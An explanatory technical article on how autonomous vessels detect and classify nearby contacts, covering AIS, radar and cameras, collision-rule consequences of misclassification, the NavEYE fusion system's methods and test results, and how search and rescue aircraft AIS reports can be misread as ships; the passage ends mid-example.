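# Classification errors in autonomous vessel perception of airborne and surface contacts

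## How an autonomous vessel decides what is around it

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat whose computers choose its course and speed, within stated conditions, without human intervention. Like any other vessel, it must obey the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which assign duties partly according to the type of each vessel in an encounter. The computers therefore have to identify what is around the vessel before they can decide how to respond. They use radar, cameras and radio broadcasts from other ships. Anything that appears as an object in this data is called a contact, whether or not the object exists. A classification error occurs when the system assigns a contact to the wrong category, such as treating a yacht under sail as a motor cruiser or a low-flying helicopter as a fast boat.

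### Remote control, automation and autonomy

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is not necessarily autonomous, because the term also covers craft that a person steers over a radio link. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and the definitions in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) help distinguish remote operation from autonomy. The code divides control into four activities: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. In remote operation, a person outside the ship operates its functions. A function is autonomous when equipment determines the control action by itself, under conditions for which its makers have designed and verified it.

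The IMO's code for autonomous ships does not define "automated" separately. In ordinary use, the word describes a machine carrying out a task that a person has set, such as an autopilot holding the heading that the officer of the watch dials in. Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* describes a range from automated ships with a crew on board, through remotely controlled ships with or without a crew, to ships that make decisions independently.

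These labels fit functions better than whole ships. Under the code, look-out, collision avoidance and route-keeping can each run in a different mode, so a vessel might classify its contacts autonomously while a remote operator approves every turn. An operator with a live camera picture may notice that a contact classified as a "motor boat" has its sails up, but an operator who sees only a symbol on a chart has to rely on the machine's classification. If collision avoidance is also autonomous, a classification error can affect the vessel's steering unless somebody uses the override that the code calls for.

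### What AIS, radar and cameras measure

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a VHF radio broadcast in which a ship reports its identity, type, position, course and speed. The receiving vessel does not measure any of these itself, so it depends on the sender's report being accurate. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, a ship under way sends its position every 2 to 10 seconds, depending on speed, but its name, dimensions and type only every six minutes. A receiver can therefore have a ship's position for several minutes before it receives the ship's type. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots (28 km/h) each close three nautical miles (5.6 km) in six minutes.

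AIS also misses any craft that does not transmit. The international carriage rule covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size, so it excludes most yachts and small motor boats. The data can also be wrong if the sender's equipment is set up incorrectly. The U.S. Coast Guard warns that some users never enter a valid identity number and transmit a number such as 123456789. If two ships within range use the same number, a display shows them as one vessel jumping back and forth between two places.

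Radar detects other craft without their cooperation. The antenna sends out radio waves and picks up their reflection. The delay gives the range (an echo from five nautical miles returns after about 62 microseconds), and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two common marine bands. S-band radar has a longer wavelength and works better in bad weather, but it can separate objects only if their bearings differ by at least 1 to 2.3 degrees. X-band radar can separate objects 0.5 to 1 degree apart and detects small targets better, though rain and snow weaken it. One degree at five nautical miles is about 160 metres, so two fishing boats working side by side can appear as a single echo.

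Both bands measure only range and bearing, so they don't provide a contact's height, name or type. Course and speed come from the contact's change in position over several sweeps of the antenna. The "blip" on the screen varies with signal resolution and the manufacturer's choice of display, as Wright explains in *Intelligent Autonomous Ship Navigation using Multi-Sensor Modalities*, so its appearance is a poor guide to what produced it. Waves also produce echoes, called sea clutter, and a small wooden or plastic boat may return less energy than the waves around it.

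Cameras supply most of the evidence about class. An image can show a sail, a trawl, a wheelhouse or a pair of lights, and each pixel corresponds to a direction. A single image does not give distance, because a 10-metre boat one kilometre away fills the same angle as a 100-metre ship ten kilometres away. Detail also falls quickly with distance. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so a 10-metre boat seen side-on at two nautical miles is about five pixels long. A thermal camera, which detects the heat that objects emit and so works at night, commonly has 640 pixels across, and over the same view the boat would fill fewer than two. Haze, glare, rain and darkness degrade the visible image, while heavy rain and hot backgrounds degrade the thermal one.

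### From detection to manoeuvre

Software turns these streams into a decision in stages. The first stage, detection, picks candidate echoes out of the radar return, draws boxes around objects in the camera frame and decodes the AIS messages. Tracking links detections over time into a track, the running estimate of one contact's position, course and speed. Data association matches reports from different sensors that come from the same object, and fusion combines the matched reports into one track with one class. *NavEYE* (2026), for example, matches AIS to radar, then adds camera detections by comparing bearings and distances. The system then assesses the risk of collision, picks a manoeuvre, steers and repeats the process.

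Errors at one stage of this chain carry over to later stages. Liu and colleagues argue that uncertainty from perception must reach the stage that assesses risk and selects the manoeuvre. For example, if the classifier identifies a contact as a sailing vessel with 60 per cent confidence but passes on only the label "sailing vessel", the planner cannot distinguish this case from one with 99 per cent confidence.

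### The closest point of approach

Two numbers summarise most encounters. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance there will be between two vessels if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is the time left until they reach that distance.

Take a flat sea with the observing vessel at the origin. Let the contact's relative position be (x, y), and let its relative velocity, the contact's velocity minus the observer's, be (u, w). After a time t the squared distance between them is (x + ut)² + (y + wt)². Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the moment of closest approach, and putting that moment back into the distance gives the CPA:

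TCPA = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

CPA = |xw − yu| / √(u² + w²)

A negative TCPA means the vessels have already passed their closest point. If both move at the same velocity, the distance between them never changes, the denominator is zero, and TCPA is undefined.

Suppose an autonomous vessel is heading north at 10 knots, and a cargo ship 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north is heading west at 12 knots. The range is 5 nautical miles, and the cargo ship's velocity relative to the autonomous vessel is (−12, −10) knots. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is 78/244 of an hour, or about 19 minutes. The distance at that point (CPA) is 4/15.6, or about 0.26 nautical miles (470 metres), which is uncomfortably close. The autonomous vessel would cross just ahead of the cargo ship.

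Mariners without a computer detect the same danger by watching the other vessel's compass bearing. Under Rule 7 of the COLREGs, they must assume a risk of collision if that bearing does not appreciably change as the vessel approaches. Here, the cargo ship's bearing moves only from 53 to 56 degrees over the first ten minutes, while the range falls from 5 to 2.4 nautical miles.

Both vessels run on engines and the cargo ship is on the autonomous vessel's starboard (right-hand) side, so the autonomous vessel must keep clear and should avoid crossing ahead. An immediate 60-degree turn to starboard takes it behind the cargo ship with a CPA of about 2 nautical miles. The same turn made ten minutes later gives a CPA of only 0.8 nautical miles, so a delay in classifying the contact reduces the passing distance.

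A one-knot error in a track can also make the difference between a near miss and a fairly ordinary crossing. If the cargo ship is really making 13 knots, the CPA is about 110 metres, less than the length of many cargo ships. If it is making 11, the CPA is nearly half a nautical mile. The formulas treat ships as points moving in straight lines, so they don't account for a ship's length.

### Why the kind of vessel matters

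The CPA formulas don't depend on what the contact is. Its class matters when the system determines which vessel has to move. The COLREGs text in *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022), published by the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, starts with duties that apply to every vessel. Rule 5 requires vessels to keep watch at all times by sight, hearing and any other means that suit the conditions, so that they can fully judge the risk of collision. Rule 7 forbids assumptions "on the basis of scanty information, especially scanty radar information", and requires vessels to treat any doubt as a risk of collision. A vessel breaks this rule if it treats a lone radar echo as a cargo ship because most echoes in the area come from cargo ships.

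Rule 18 then ranks vessels in sight of one another. A power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of a vessel not under command (one that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre), a vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre (one whose work, such as dredging or cable-laying, prevents her from manoeuvring out of the way), a vessel engaged in fishing, and a sailing vessel. A sailing vessel gives way to the first three, and a separate rule based on the wind applies between two sailing vessels. A fishing vessel, so far as possible, keeps clear of vessels not under command or restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. Some duties override the ranking. An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the one ahead, whatever type each is, and special rules apply in narrow channels and traffic lanes.

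These classes depend as much on what a vessel is doing as on its hull, which makes them hard for an image classifier to assign. A yacht using both its sails and its engine counts as power-driven, and by day it should show a cone, point downwards, to signal this. A trawler steaming home with its nets aboard is an ordinary power-driven vessel, and so is a boat trailing trolling lines, because the lines do not restrict its movement. A system can therefore recognise the hull correctly and still get the legal class wrong. AIS position reports include a navigational status, but crews set it by hand and may forget to change it.

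A contact's class can reverse which vessel must give way. The autonomous vessel is again heading north at 10 knots under engine. A yacht under sail is 3.5 nautical miles off its port (left-hand) bow, at a relative position of (−1.8, 3), heading east at 6 knots. The relative velocity is (6, −10), which gives a CPA of zero and a TCPA of 18 minutes. Under Rule 18 the autonomous vessel must keep clear. But if its classifier reports a motor boat, it applies the crossing rule instead, under which a power-driven vessel gives way to another on its starboard side. The yacht would then have to give way, and Rule 17 would require the autonomous vessel to hold its course and speed. The yacht's skipper correctly expects the autonomous vessel to keep clear, so both vessels hold course.

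Rule 17 allows a vessel holding its course to act once the other is plainly failing to, and requires it to act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. By then most of the 18 minutes have gone. Classing the yacht as power-driven can also spoil the late manoeuvre. The natural way to clear the yacht is to turn to port and pass behind it, but under Rule 17 a power-driven vessel holding its course should not turn to port for another power-driven vessel on its port side.

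Giving way to every contact can create a risk of collision. If the system mistakes a motor boat for a yacht, the autonomous vessel turns to port to pass behind it, while the motor boat, which has the duty to give way, turns to starboard to pass behind the autonomous vessel. The two have then turned towards each other. The rules depend on one vessel being predictable while the other gives way, but they offer little help to a system that cannot tell which role it has. They specify what to assume when in doubt about the risk of collision, whether one vessel is overtaking another, or whether a meeting is head-on, but Rule 18 has no such clause for doubt about a vessel's class.

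Correctly classifying a vessel does not always settle which collision rules apply to it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) examined a collision off Jebel Ali between the outbound *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra I*, which was waiting for a pilot near the channel entrance at one or two knots. Nobody disputed that both vessels were power-driven, but the trial judge held that the crossing rule did not bind the *Alexandra I* because she was not on a sufficiently defined course. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision, and the UK Supreme Court reversed it in 2021.

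Rules 11 to 18, including the ranking of vessels by class, apply only to vessels in sight of one another. When fog or other restricted visibility prevents vessels from seeing each other, Rule 19 applies instead, and it sets no order of priority by class. It requires a vessel that detects another by radar alone to judge the risk and take avoiding action in ample time. "In sight" means visible to the eye, and Norton Rose Fulbright argue that detecting a ship through fog with an infrared camera would not change which rule applies. The autonomous system therefore has to estimate what a human watchkeeper could see, as well as what its own sensors can detect.

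### Four ways to be wrong

A false contact is a track that corresponds to no real object. If the tracker follows a patch of sea clutter or rain for several sweeps, it assigns the patch a course, a speed and a closest point of approach, as it would for a ship, and the vessel turns or slows unnecessarily. On an empty ocean this wastes some time, but in traffic the turn may breach the vessel's duty to another ship to hold its course. That ship's watchkeeper sees no reason for the turn and has to guess what the vessel will do next.

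A missed contact is a real object that the system is not tracking. The system computes no CPA for it and plans as though the water were clear, so it may steer the vessel into the object while avoiding something else. Rule 6 lists small vessels, ice and other floating objects as things radar may miss. Designers can reduce missed contacts by accepting fainter echoes, but this also produces more false contacts.

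In a misclassification, the system tracks the contact, perhaps to within a few metres, but assigns it the wrong class. The effect on the manoeuvre depends on which classes the system confuses. Labelling a tanker as a container ship changes nothing under Rule 18, since both are normally power-driven, but labelling a sailing yacht as a motor boat can reverse which vessel must give way. A classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a weak guide to its safety, because a classifier can score highly and still often make the few errors that change which rule applies. Class also affects how the planner predicts a contact's movement, so software that labels a drifting skiff as a buoy will not allow for the skiff starting its engine.

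Wrong association means joining reports from different objects or failing to join reports from the same one, and it can cause any of the other three errors. Suppose a coaster and a small fishing boat are 300 metres apart, and only the coaster transmits AIS. If the software attaches the coaster's broadcast to the fishing boat's echo, it labels the fishing boat a cargo ship. If it merges both echoes into one track, the fishing boat disappears from the display. If it fails to connect the coaster's broadcast with the coaster's own echo, the display shows an extra ship that does not exist. If the match switches from one boat to the other within ten seconds, the track appears to jump 300 metres, an apparent speed of 58 knots, and any CPA computed from that velocity is meaningless.

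## A fusion system step by step: NavEYE

NavEYE is a shipboard system that combines data from AIS, radar and one visible-light camera into a single picture of the ships around a vessel. A team at Wuhan University of Technology described it in *NavEYE* in July 2026. Once a second, the software matches AIS reports to radar contacts, merges each matched pair into one track, and searches the camera image for the corresponding ship. A monitor then shows the video with a box around each ship, labelled with the ship's identity, position, speed, course and collision risk. The published system warns an operator and does not choose manoeuvres, but an autonomous vessel would need the same steps before it could choose one.

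### Matching AIS reports to radar contacts

At any moment the software holds a list of AIS reports and a list of radar contacts, and it has to work out which belong together. It describes each entry by latitude, longitude, speed and course. For one AIS report and one radar contact, let Δlat, Δlon, Δs and Δc be the differences in these four quantities, with Δc taken the short way round the compass, so that courses of 359 and 1 degrees differ by 2. The mismatch between the two, called the Mahalanobis distance, is

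D = √[(Δlat/σ_lat)² + (Δlon/σ_lon)² + (Δs/σ_s)² + (Δc/σ_c)²]

Each σ is the typical disagreement the developers expect in that quantity. Dividing by it puts positions, speeds and courses on a common scale. They set σ_lat and σ_lon to 0.005, and σ_s and σ_c to 3. They give no units, but degrees would fit for position and course, and knots for speed.

The software discards any pair with D above 3, a step called gating. With these settings the gate is wide. An AIS report and an echo with the same speed and course can be 0.015 degrees of latitude apart, about 1.7 kilometres, and still pass. A separation of 300 metres, like that between the coaster and the fishing boat in the earlier example, gives a D of only about 0.5. The software therefore relies mainly on speed and course to tell neighbouring ships apart, and these can't distinguish two boats travelling side by side.

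Several pairs usually pass the gate, so the software applies the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch. Suppose report A has a mismatch of 0.5 with echo 1 and 0.6 with echo 2, while report B has 0.7 with echo 1 and 2.5 with echo 2. Choosing the smallest single mismatch first would pair A with 1 and leave B with 2, for a total of 3.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.3. It can only choose among the echoes it has, so if the radar loses the coaster's echo, it may pair the coaster's report with the fishing boat's echo.

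### Weights that change with distance

Once the software has paired a report with an echo, it averages them. For latitude, longitude and speed, the fused value is

x_f = w_a x_a + w_r x_r

where x_a is the AIS value, x_r is the radar value, and the weights w_a and w_r add up to 1. Course uses the same weights, again the short way round the compass. The weights are

w_a = σ_r² / (σ_a² + σ_r²)

w_r = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_r²)

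Here σ_a² and σ_r² are the error variances (average squared errors) of AIS and radar. The source with the larger error variance gets the smaller weight. If the two errors are random, independent and average zero, these weights minimise the variance of the fused value.

NavEYE treats the AIS variance as constant because it comes mainly from satellite positioning. A radar beam widens as it travels, so the same angular error produces a larger position error farther away. NavEYE therefore models the radar variance as σ_r² = σ_base² + βd², where d is the distance, σ_base² is the radar's minimum variance, and β sets how fast the variance grows with distance.

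The following figures are illustrative and do not come from NavEYE's tests. They assume an AIS error of 10 metres and a radar error of 1% of range. The last column gives the error in the fused position if the AIS report is wrong by 500 metres and the radar is exactly right.

| Distance | Radar error | AIS weight | Radar weight | Fused error from a 500 m AIS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 5 m | 20% | 80% | 100 m |
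| 1 km | 10 m | 50% | 50% | 250 m |
| 2 km | 20 m | 80% | 20% | 400 m |
| 5 km | 50 m | 96% | 4% | 481 m |
| 10 km | 100 m | 99% | 1% | 495 m |

AIS and radar have equal weight at 1 kilometre, but at 5 kilometres AIS has about 96% of the weight. If the AIS position is wrong by 500 metres at that range, a correct radar echo reduces the error by only 19 metres. The remaining 481 metres is more than the cargo ship's passing distance in the earlier crossing example. The gate would not reject the report, because a 500-metre error to the north or south gives a D of about 0.9. The formula has no term for a wrong report, whether it comes from a faulty receiver or a deliberately false broadcast.

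The assumed error of 1% of range is fairly generous to the radar. The IMO performance standard allows a range error of 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater, and a bearing error of 1 degree. At 5 kilometres, a bearing error of 1 degree is 87 metres across the beam, and a radar with errors that large would get even less weight than it does in the table.

The constants printed for NavEYE do not produce the behaviour its developers describe. They write that the fused result relies more on radar at short distances, but they give 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the AIS variance and 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the radar's minimum, which puts more than 99.98% of the weight on AIS at every distance. The exponent may be a misprint, because these values would make the fused track almost identical to the AIS track, and the two had clearly different errors in the tests.

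### When a source drops out

AIS reports arrive irregularly, and radar can lose a ship in sea clutter. For the tests, the developers put all the data on a common one-second clock by predicting each ship's motion between reports. These predictions assume the ship keeps moving as before, so they are wrong if it has turned since its last report.

If one source disappears altogether, switching straight to the other can make the track jump. NavEYE instead blends the surviving sensor's value with a prediction from the old track. If the last two fused values were x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, the prediction for time t is

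x̂ = x₂ + (x₂ − x₁)(t − t₂)/(t₂ − t₁)

and the output is

x_c = e^(−λΔt) x̂ + (1 − e^(−λΔt)) x_s

where x_s is the value from the surviving sensor, Δt is the time since the other source disappeared, and λ, set to 0.5, controls how quickly the prediction fades. If Δt is in seconds, the prediction has 61% of the weight after one second, 8% after five and less than 1% after ten.

The developers tested this by removing one source from recorded data. When they removed AIS, the position jumped by 23 metres instead of the 210 metres seen with direct switching, and the average deviation during the gap was 38 metres instead of 144. When they removed radar, the jump was 22 metres instead of 62, and the average deviation was 6 metres instead of 33. If Δt is in seconds, averages this low suggest that the gaps lasted only a few seconds, because after that the output nearly equals the remaining sensor's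 value.

When a second source appears, however, NavEYE applies the distance-dependent weights at once, without smoothing. With the weights in the example above, a radar-only track at 5 kilometres that gains an AIS report moves 96% of the way to the AIS position in one step.

### Matching tracks to the camera image

The camera stage starts with YOLO11n, a small neural network that draws a box around each ship it finds. The developers trained it on 100,576 images in which every vessel is labelled "ship". *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using a single label: more than a third of the ships in the images cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, too few to identify a type reliably, and ship type is not a primary concern in collision avoidance. The first reason is sound. The second is hard to reconcile with Rule 18 of the COLREGs, under which vessel type can determine who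 must give way, because NavEYE's camera stage does not distinguish sailing vessels from power-driven ones. Any vessel type has to come from AIS, so a wrong match can assign the wrong type, and a yacht without AIS has no type at all.

To match boxes to tracks, the software compares bearings and distances. It calculates each track's bearing relative to the bow from the latitudes and longitudes of the two vessels. For a box in the image, the bearing α is

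α = arctan[(u − W/2)/f], with f = W / (2 tan(h/2))

where u is the horizontal pixel position of the middle of the box's bottom edge, W is the image width, h is the camera's horizontal field of view, and f is the focal length in pixels. NavEYE's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 62.82 degrees, so f is about 1,572 pixels, and a ship 500 pixels right of centre is about 18 degrees to starboard. (The published formula has W/2 − u, which would make starboard bearings negative for boxes while they are positive for tracks.)

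Two ships can share a bearing, so the software also uses a rough measure of distance. For a track this is d_t = R/R_max, the range R divided by the radar's current maximum range. For a box it is d_v = (H − y)/H, where H is the image height and y is the position of the box's bottom edge, counted in pixels from the top. Ships further away sit higher in the picture, so d_v rises with distance. The cost of matching a track to a box is

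k = ω_b (Δb/θ_max) + ω_d |d_t − d_v|

where Δb is the difference in bearing, θ_max is the largest bearing error allowed, and the weights ω_b and ω_d add up to 1. The developers gave bearing 60 to 65% of the weight. The software rejects any pair whose cost exceeds a threshold γ, between 0.50 and 0.85 depending on the waters, and the Hungarian algorithm chooses among the rest.

At long range, the distance measure is sensitive to small shifts in the image. The camera is 12.5 metres above the water and has a vertical field of view of 36.7 degrees across 1,080 pixels, so the waterlines of ships 1 and 5 kilometres away are only about 17 pixels apart. If the vessel pitches by one degree, the whole image shifts by nearly 30 pixels. The developers list pitching as a limitation and propose correcting for it with motion sensors. They also list waves that hide the bottom of a ship as a limitation.

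### What the tests measured

The test data came from one 135-minute return voyage from Dinghai South Port in Zhoushan, on China's east coast. The developers annotated 1,783 images by hand, with 75,781 correct AIS–radar pairs and 5,541 correct matches between tracks and boxes. They did not count encounters between vessels or test avoidance decisions. In the table below, precision is the share of the system's pairings that were correct, and recall is the share of true pairs that it found.

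| Waters | Minutes | AIS–radar precision | AIS–radar recall | Camera matches correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 50 | 84.6% | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| Narrow channels | 30 | 83.6% | 86.9% | 74.9% |
| Ports and anchorages | 55 | 82.0% | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| All | 135 | 83.3% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

One in six AIS–radar pairings was therefore wrong, and the system missed one true pair in five. Recall was lowest in ports and anchorages. Crowding is one likely cause, and the gate on course may be another. An anchored ship barely moves, so its reported course can swing widely, and the system rejects even a true pair if the two courses differ by more than 9 degrees.

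The developers compared the AIS–radar step with three older methods using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. NavEYE scored 0.814 overall. Grey relational analysis, which ranks pairs by similarity, scored 0.809. Joint probabilistic data association, which weighs several possible matches by their probability, scored 0.682, and multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps alternative sets of matches open, scored 0.518. The narrow margin over grey relational analysis is doubtful, because that method's published overall precision of 81.9% is hard to reconcile with its precision of 60.4% in ports and anchorages, where much of the data came from. In those waters NavEYE had a much clearer lead, scoring 0.781 against 0.661.

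The developers tested the system with parts removed. With position alone, the precision of AIS–radar matching was 62.9%. Adding speed raised it to 72.7%, adding course instead raised it to 78.8%, and using both gave 83.3%. In the camera step, bearing alone matched 32.3% of pairs correctly. Bearing and distance together reached 73.1% when the system matched each track to its nearest box, and 83.1% when it used the Hungarian algorithm. The developers chose the cost weights and threshold separately for each type of water and used all the annotated images for testing, so the results do not show how well those settings would work on another coast. The detector's training images also came from the waters around Zhoushan.

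To measure the accuracy of fused tracks, the developers put a GPS logger on a 62-metre ferry. The root-mean-square position error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 215 metres for radar alone, 87 for AIS alone and 70 for NavEYE. An average with fixed weights was worse than AIS alone, at 100 metres, which supports the case for adjusting the weights. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that combines predictions with new measurements, came closest to NavEYE at 76 metres. The AIS error was far above the 10 metres in the illustration. Reporting delay may explain part of the difference, since a ferry at 12 knots covers 62 metres in ten seconds.

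NavEYE's average course error for the ferry was 9.9 degrees. If the cargo ship's course in the earlier crossing example were wrong by that much, its predicted position at closest approach would shift by about two-thirds of a nautical mile, more than twice the predicted passing distance. The ferry was large, regular in its movements and equipped with AIS, so these figures are weak evidence of how well NavEYE would track a small boat that only the radar can see.

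The tests included nothing airborne. NavEYE gives each position as a latitude and longitude, without height, and its camera step assumes that the bottom of each box rests on the water. The distance formula would therefore treat a low-flying helicopter's height in the image as extra distance. The detector also has no class for buoys, swimmers or debris. The voyage was mainly in normal light and visibility, and the developers list rain, fog and strong backlight among the conditions their data lack.

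### Fog, rain, glare and darkness

Those conditions are the subject of the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, which has the same lead author as NavEYE. It sets out what disturbs each sensor:

| Condition | Visible-light camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast, then distant ships | Less affected | Little effect |
| Rain | Streaks and lower contrast | Heavy rain weakens the image | Weaker signal, especially in X-band |
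| Glare | Reflections hide ships and outlines | Little effect, but hot backgrounds interfere | No effect |
| Darkness | Low contrast and more noise | Still works | No effect |

Weather barely affects AIS. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives precise shapes at short range but suffers in rain, snow and haze.

The survey's model of haze shows why distant ships disappear first. The brightness g that the camera records at a point is

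g = f t + A(1 − t)

where f is the brightness without haze, t is the fraction of light that gets through, and A is the brightness of the haze itself. The difference between a ship and its background shrinks in proportion to t. If half the light survives each kilometre, only about 3% survives five, and a dark hull nearly matches the grey behind it.

Measured results look less alarming than this, partly because of how researchers select images. Liang and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which measures how well a detector finds ships and draws tight boxes around them. Their best detector scored 71.9 in normal conditions, 72.9 in fog, 72.9 in low light, 70.7 in glare and 65.5 in rain. Fog apparently did no harm. But the team had removed every image without a visible ship, and people can only label ships they can see, so a ship completely hidden by fog could not count as a miss.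 The foggy images average 2.9 labelled ships, against 4.0 in normal conditions. Hidden ships could explain that gap, but so could differences between the scenes.

Earlier work has a similar gap. Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*, matched AIS reports to ships in webcam images of the Elbe in Hamburg and got 74.8% of the matches right. The filter they used to remove images without ships had also removed images with heavy fog, darkness or raindrops on the lens.

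Adding sensors should help when the camera fails, but the benefit depends on how a network learns to combine its inputs. *WaterScenes* (Yao et al., 2023) found that radar improved detection on inland waters in bad light and weather. *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025), which recorded colour, thermal and lidar data on Slovenian waters, found that fused networks relied heavily on the colour camera. Because the camera provides enough information by day, the networks learn little from the other sensors that they can use at night. Muhovič and Perš address this by running each training example twice, the second time with the colour image blanked out.

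A 2026 competition used the same data to measure the problem. Teams had to mark each part of a scene as water, sky, fixed obstacle or moving obstacle. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report the overlap between marked and true areas, where 100 is a perfect match. For moving obstacles, the winning entry scored 78.8 by day and 35.4 at night. The other two teams fell from 70.3 to 7.4 and from 60.7 to 13.5. Darkness may not account for the whole drop, since the night images all came from one river, while the daytime images also covered a lake and the sea. Still, no entry scored even half as high at night as by day, although all of them had thermal and lidar data, which darkness barely affects.

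Thermal cameras also have trouble with small objects. In a separate contest on thermal images, Kiefer and colleagues found that 63% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning method reached an average precision of 49, compared with 31 for the organisers' baseline, but it took two to three minutes per image, during which a vessel at 15 knots travels at least half a nautical mile. The baseline processed about 32 images a second.

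Liu and colleagues conclude that fusion in restricted visibility remains an open problem, because sensors can degrade at different times and give conflicting readings. They recommend weighting each sensor by its current reliability. NavEYE's weights change only with distance, so radar gets the same weight in heavy rain as in clear air.

In thick fog, AIS and radar can still give a ship's position, and losing the camera matters less under the collision rules because Rule 19 sets no priority by vessel type. Darkness and glare are harder because ships can often still see each other's lights or outlines, so Rule 18 applies, which does set priority by type. For a yacht without AIS, the type then has to come from a camera that performs poorly in these conditions.

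## Search and rescue aircraft in AIS data

Search and rescue (SAR) helicopters and aeroplanes can carry AIS transmitters, which let ships and other aircraft in a rescue follow their movements. These transmitters use the same radio channels as those on ships, so an autonomous vessel's AIS receiver picks up both. If the vessel's software treats an aircraft's report as a ship's, the aircraft appears as a vessel on the water, possibly at a tenth of its real speed.

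No known report describes a trial or accident in which an autonomous vessel mistook an aircraft for a vessel, through AIS or any other sensor. The failure described here is derived from the message formats. At least one published format table appears to contain the speed error, but it is unknown how often working software makes the same mistake.

### How an aircraft appears in AIS

The first six bits of an AIS message hold its number, which determines what the remaining bits mean. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio standards, defines the formats. Ships that must carry AIS report their position in Messages 1, 2 and 3, while aircraft use Message 9. ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026) sets the reporting interval for Message 9 at 10 seconds, or 2 seconds while the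 aircraft is changing course, speed or altitude.

Both kinds of position report are 168 bits long, and they share much of their layout:

| Bits | Ship (Messages 1 to 3) | Aircraft (Message 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Message number | Message number |
| 7–38 | Repeat count and identity number | Same |
| 39–50 | Navigational status and rate of turn | Altitude in metres |
| 51–60 | Speed in tenths of a knot | Speed in whole knots |
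| 61–116 | Position accuracy, longitude and latitude | Same |
| 117–128 | Course | Same |
| 129–137 | Heading | Time stamp, type of altitude sensor, two unused bits |
| 138–168 | Time stamp and radio settings | Unused bits and radio settings |

A ten-bit speed field has 1,024 possible values. In steps of a tenth of a knot, its maximum speed is 102.2 knots, which is enough for almost any ship but too low for many aircraft. In steps of one knot, the maximum is 1,022 knots.

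An aircraft sends its name in a separate message. Under ITU's *Technical characteristics for an automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2014), aircraft send it in both Message 5, which ships use for their name, type, dimensions, draught and destination, and Message 24, which small craft use. ITU now lists that edition as superseded by the 2026 edition, which is less consistent. Its general description of aircraft stations mentions only Messages 9 and 24. Its entry for Message 5 first reserves the message for ships, but then allows existing aircraft equipment to keep using it and new equipment to use either Message 5 or the first part of Message 24. Receivers therefore have to handle aircraft data in both messages.

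Neither message has a type code for a rescue aircraft. The U.S. Coast Guard's table for Message 5, taken from the 2014 edition, marks the ship-type field as not applicable to SAR aircraft. The field's default value, 0, means "not available or no ship", so an aircraft sending it looks the same as a ship whose crew never entered a type. Code 51 means a search and rescue vessel, so a helicopter set up with that code would look like a rescue boat. The dimensions are zero by default, but national authorities may decide that aircraft should send their real size, in which case a 20-metre helicopter has the dimensions of a fishing boat. The clearest sign of an aircraft is the name, which should be "SAR AIRCRAFT" followed by the registration number.

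The message number is in every report, but the name is sent only every six minutes and may arrive too late to help. If a helicopter at 120 knots and a vessel at 10 knots approach each other head-on, they close the last 5 nautical miles in 2.3 minutes. Even with perfect reception, the chance that the name arrives in that time is only about 38%.

### Assumptions that fail

Software designed for ships may wrongly treat every AIS sender as a ship, place every position at sea level, and read every speed on the same scale. Message 9 can cause all three errors, and other messages can cause some of them.

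Shore stations, buoys and lighthouses also transmit AIS. Some of the buoys are "virtual", meaning that an authority broadcasts a position for a navigation mark that does not physically exist. Emergency transmitters are harder for software to identify because they use Message 1, the ordinary ship format. They may be on a liferaft or attached to a person in the water. Their navigational status is 14, which ITU reserves for active emergency transmitters, so software that ignores the status field would classify a person in the water as a ship.

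The speed scale also varies among messages from ships. Message 27, a shortened report intended mainly for satellites, gives speed in whole knots up to 62. If an autonomous vessel receives traffic data over a satellite link and its software reads the speed as tenths of a knot, a ship moving at 12 knots appears to be moving at 1.2 knots.

Aircraft may also become more common in AIS data. The 2014 edition restricted Message 9 to aircraft in SAR operations. The 2026 edition also allows it for "other safety-related communications", although one of its summary tables still lists the message as SAR only.

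Rule 18 of the COLREGs, which ranks vessels, does not cover a helicopter in flight. The rules define a vessel as a craft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water, which includes a seaplane but not an ordinary helicopter. Once software has labelled the helicopter a ship of unknown type, however, it has to apply some steering rule, most likely the one for power-driven vessels.

### A helicopter at 120 knots becomes a ship at 12

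A helicopter flying at 120 knots transmits the number 120 in the speed field of Message 9. A receiver that reads the field in tenths of a knot records 12 knots. This is an ordinary speed for a cargo ship, so a simple limit on ship speeds will not catch the error.

Suppose an autonomous vessel is heading north at 10 knots and the helicopter is 5 nautical miles ahead, flying south. The real closing speed is 130 knots, so

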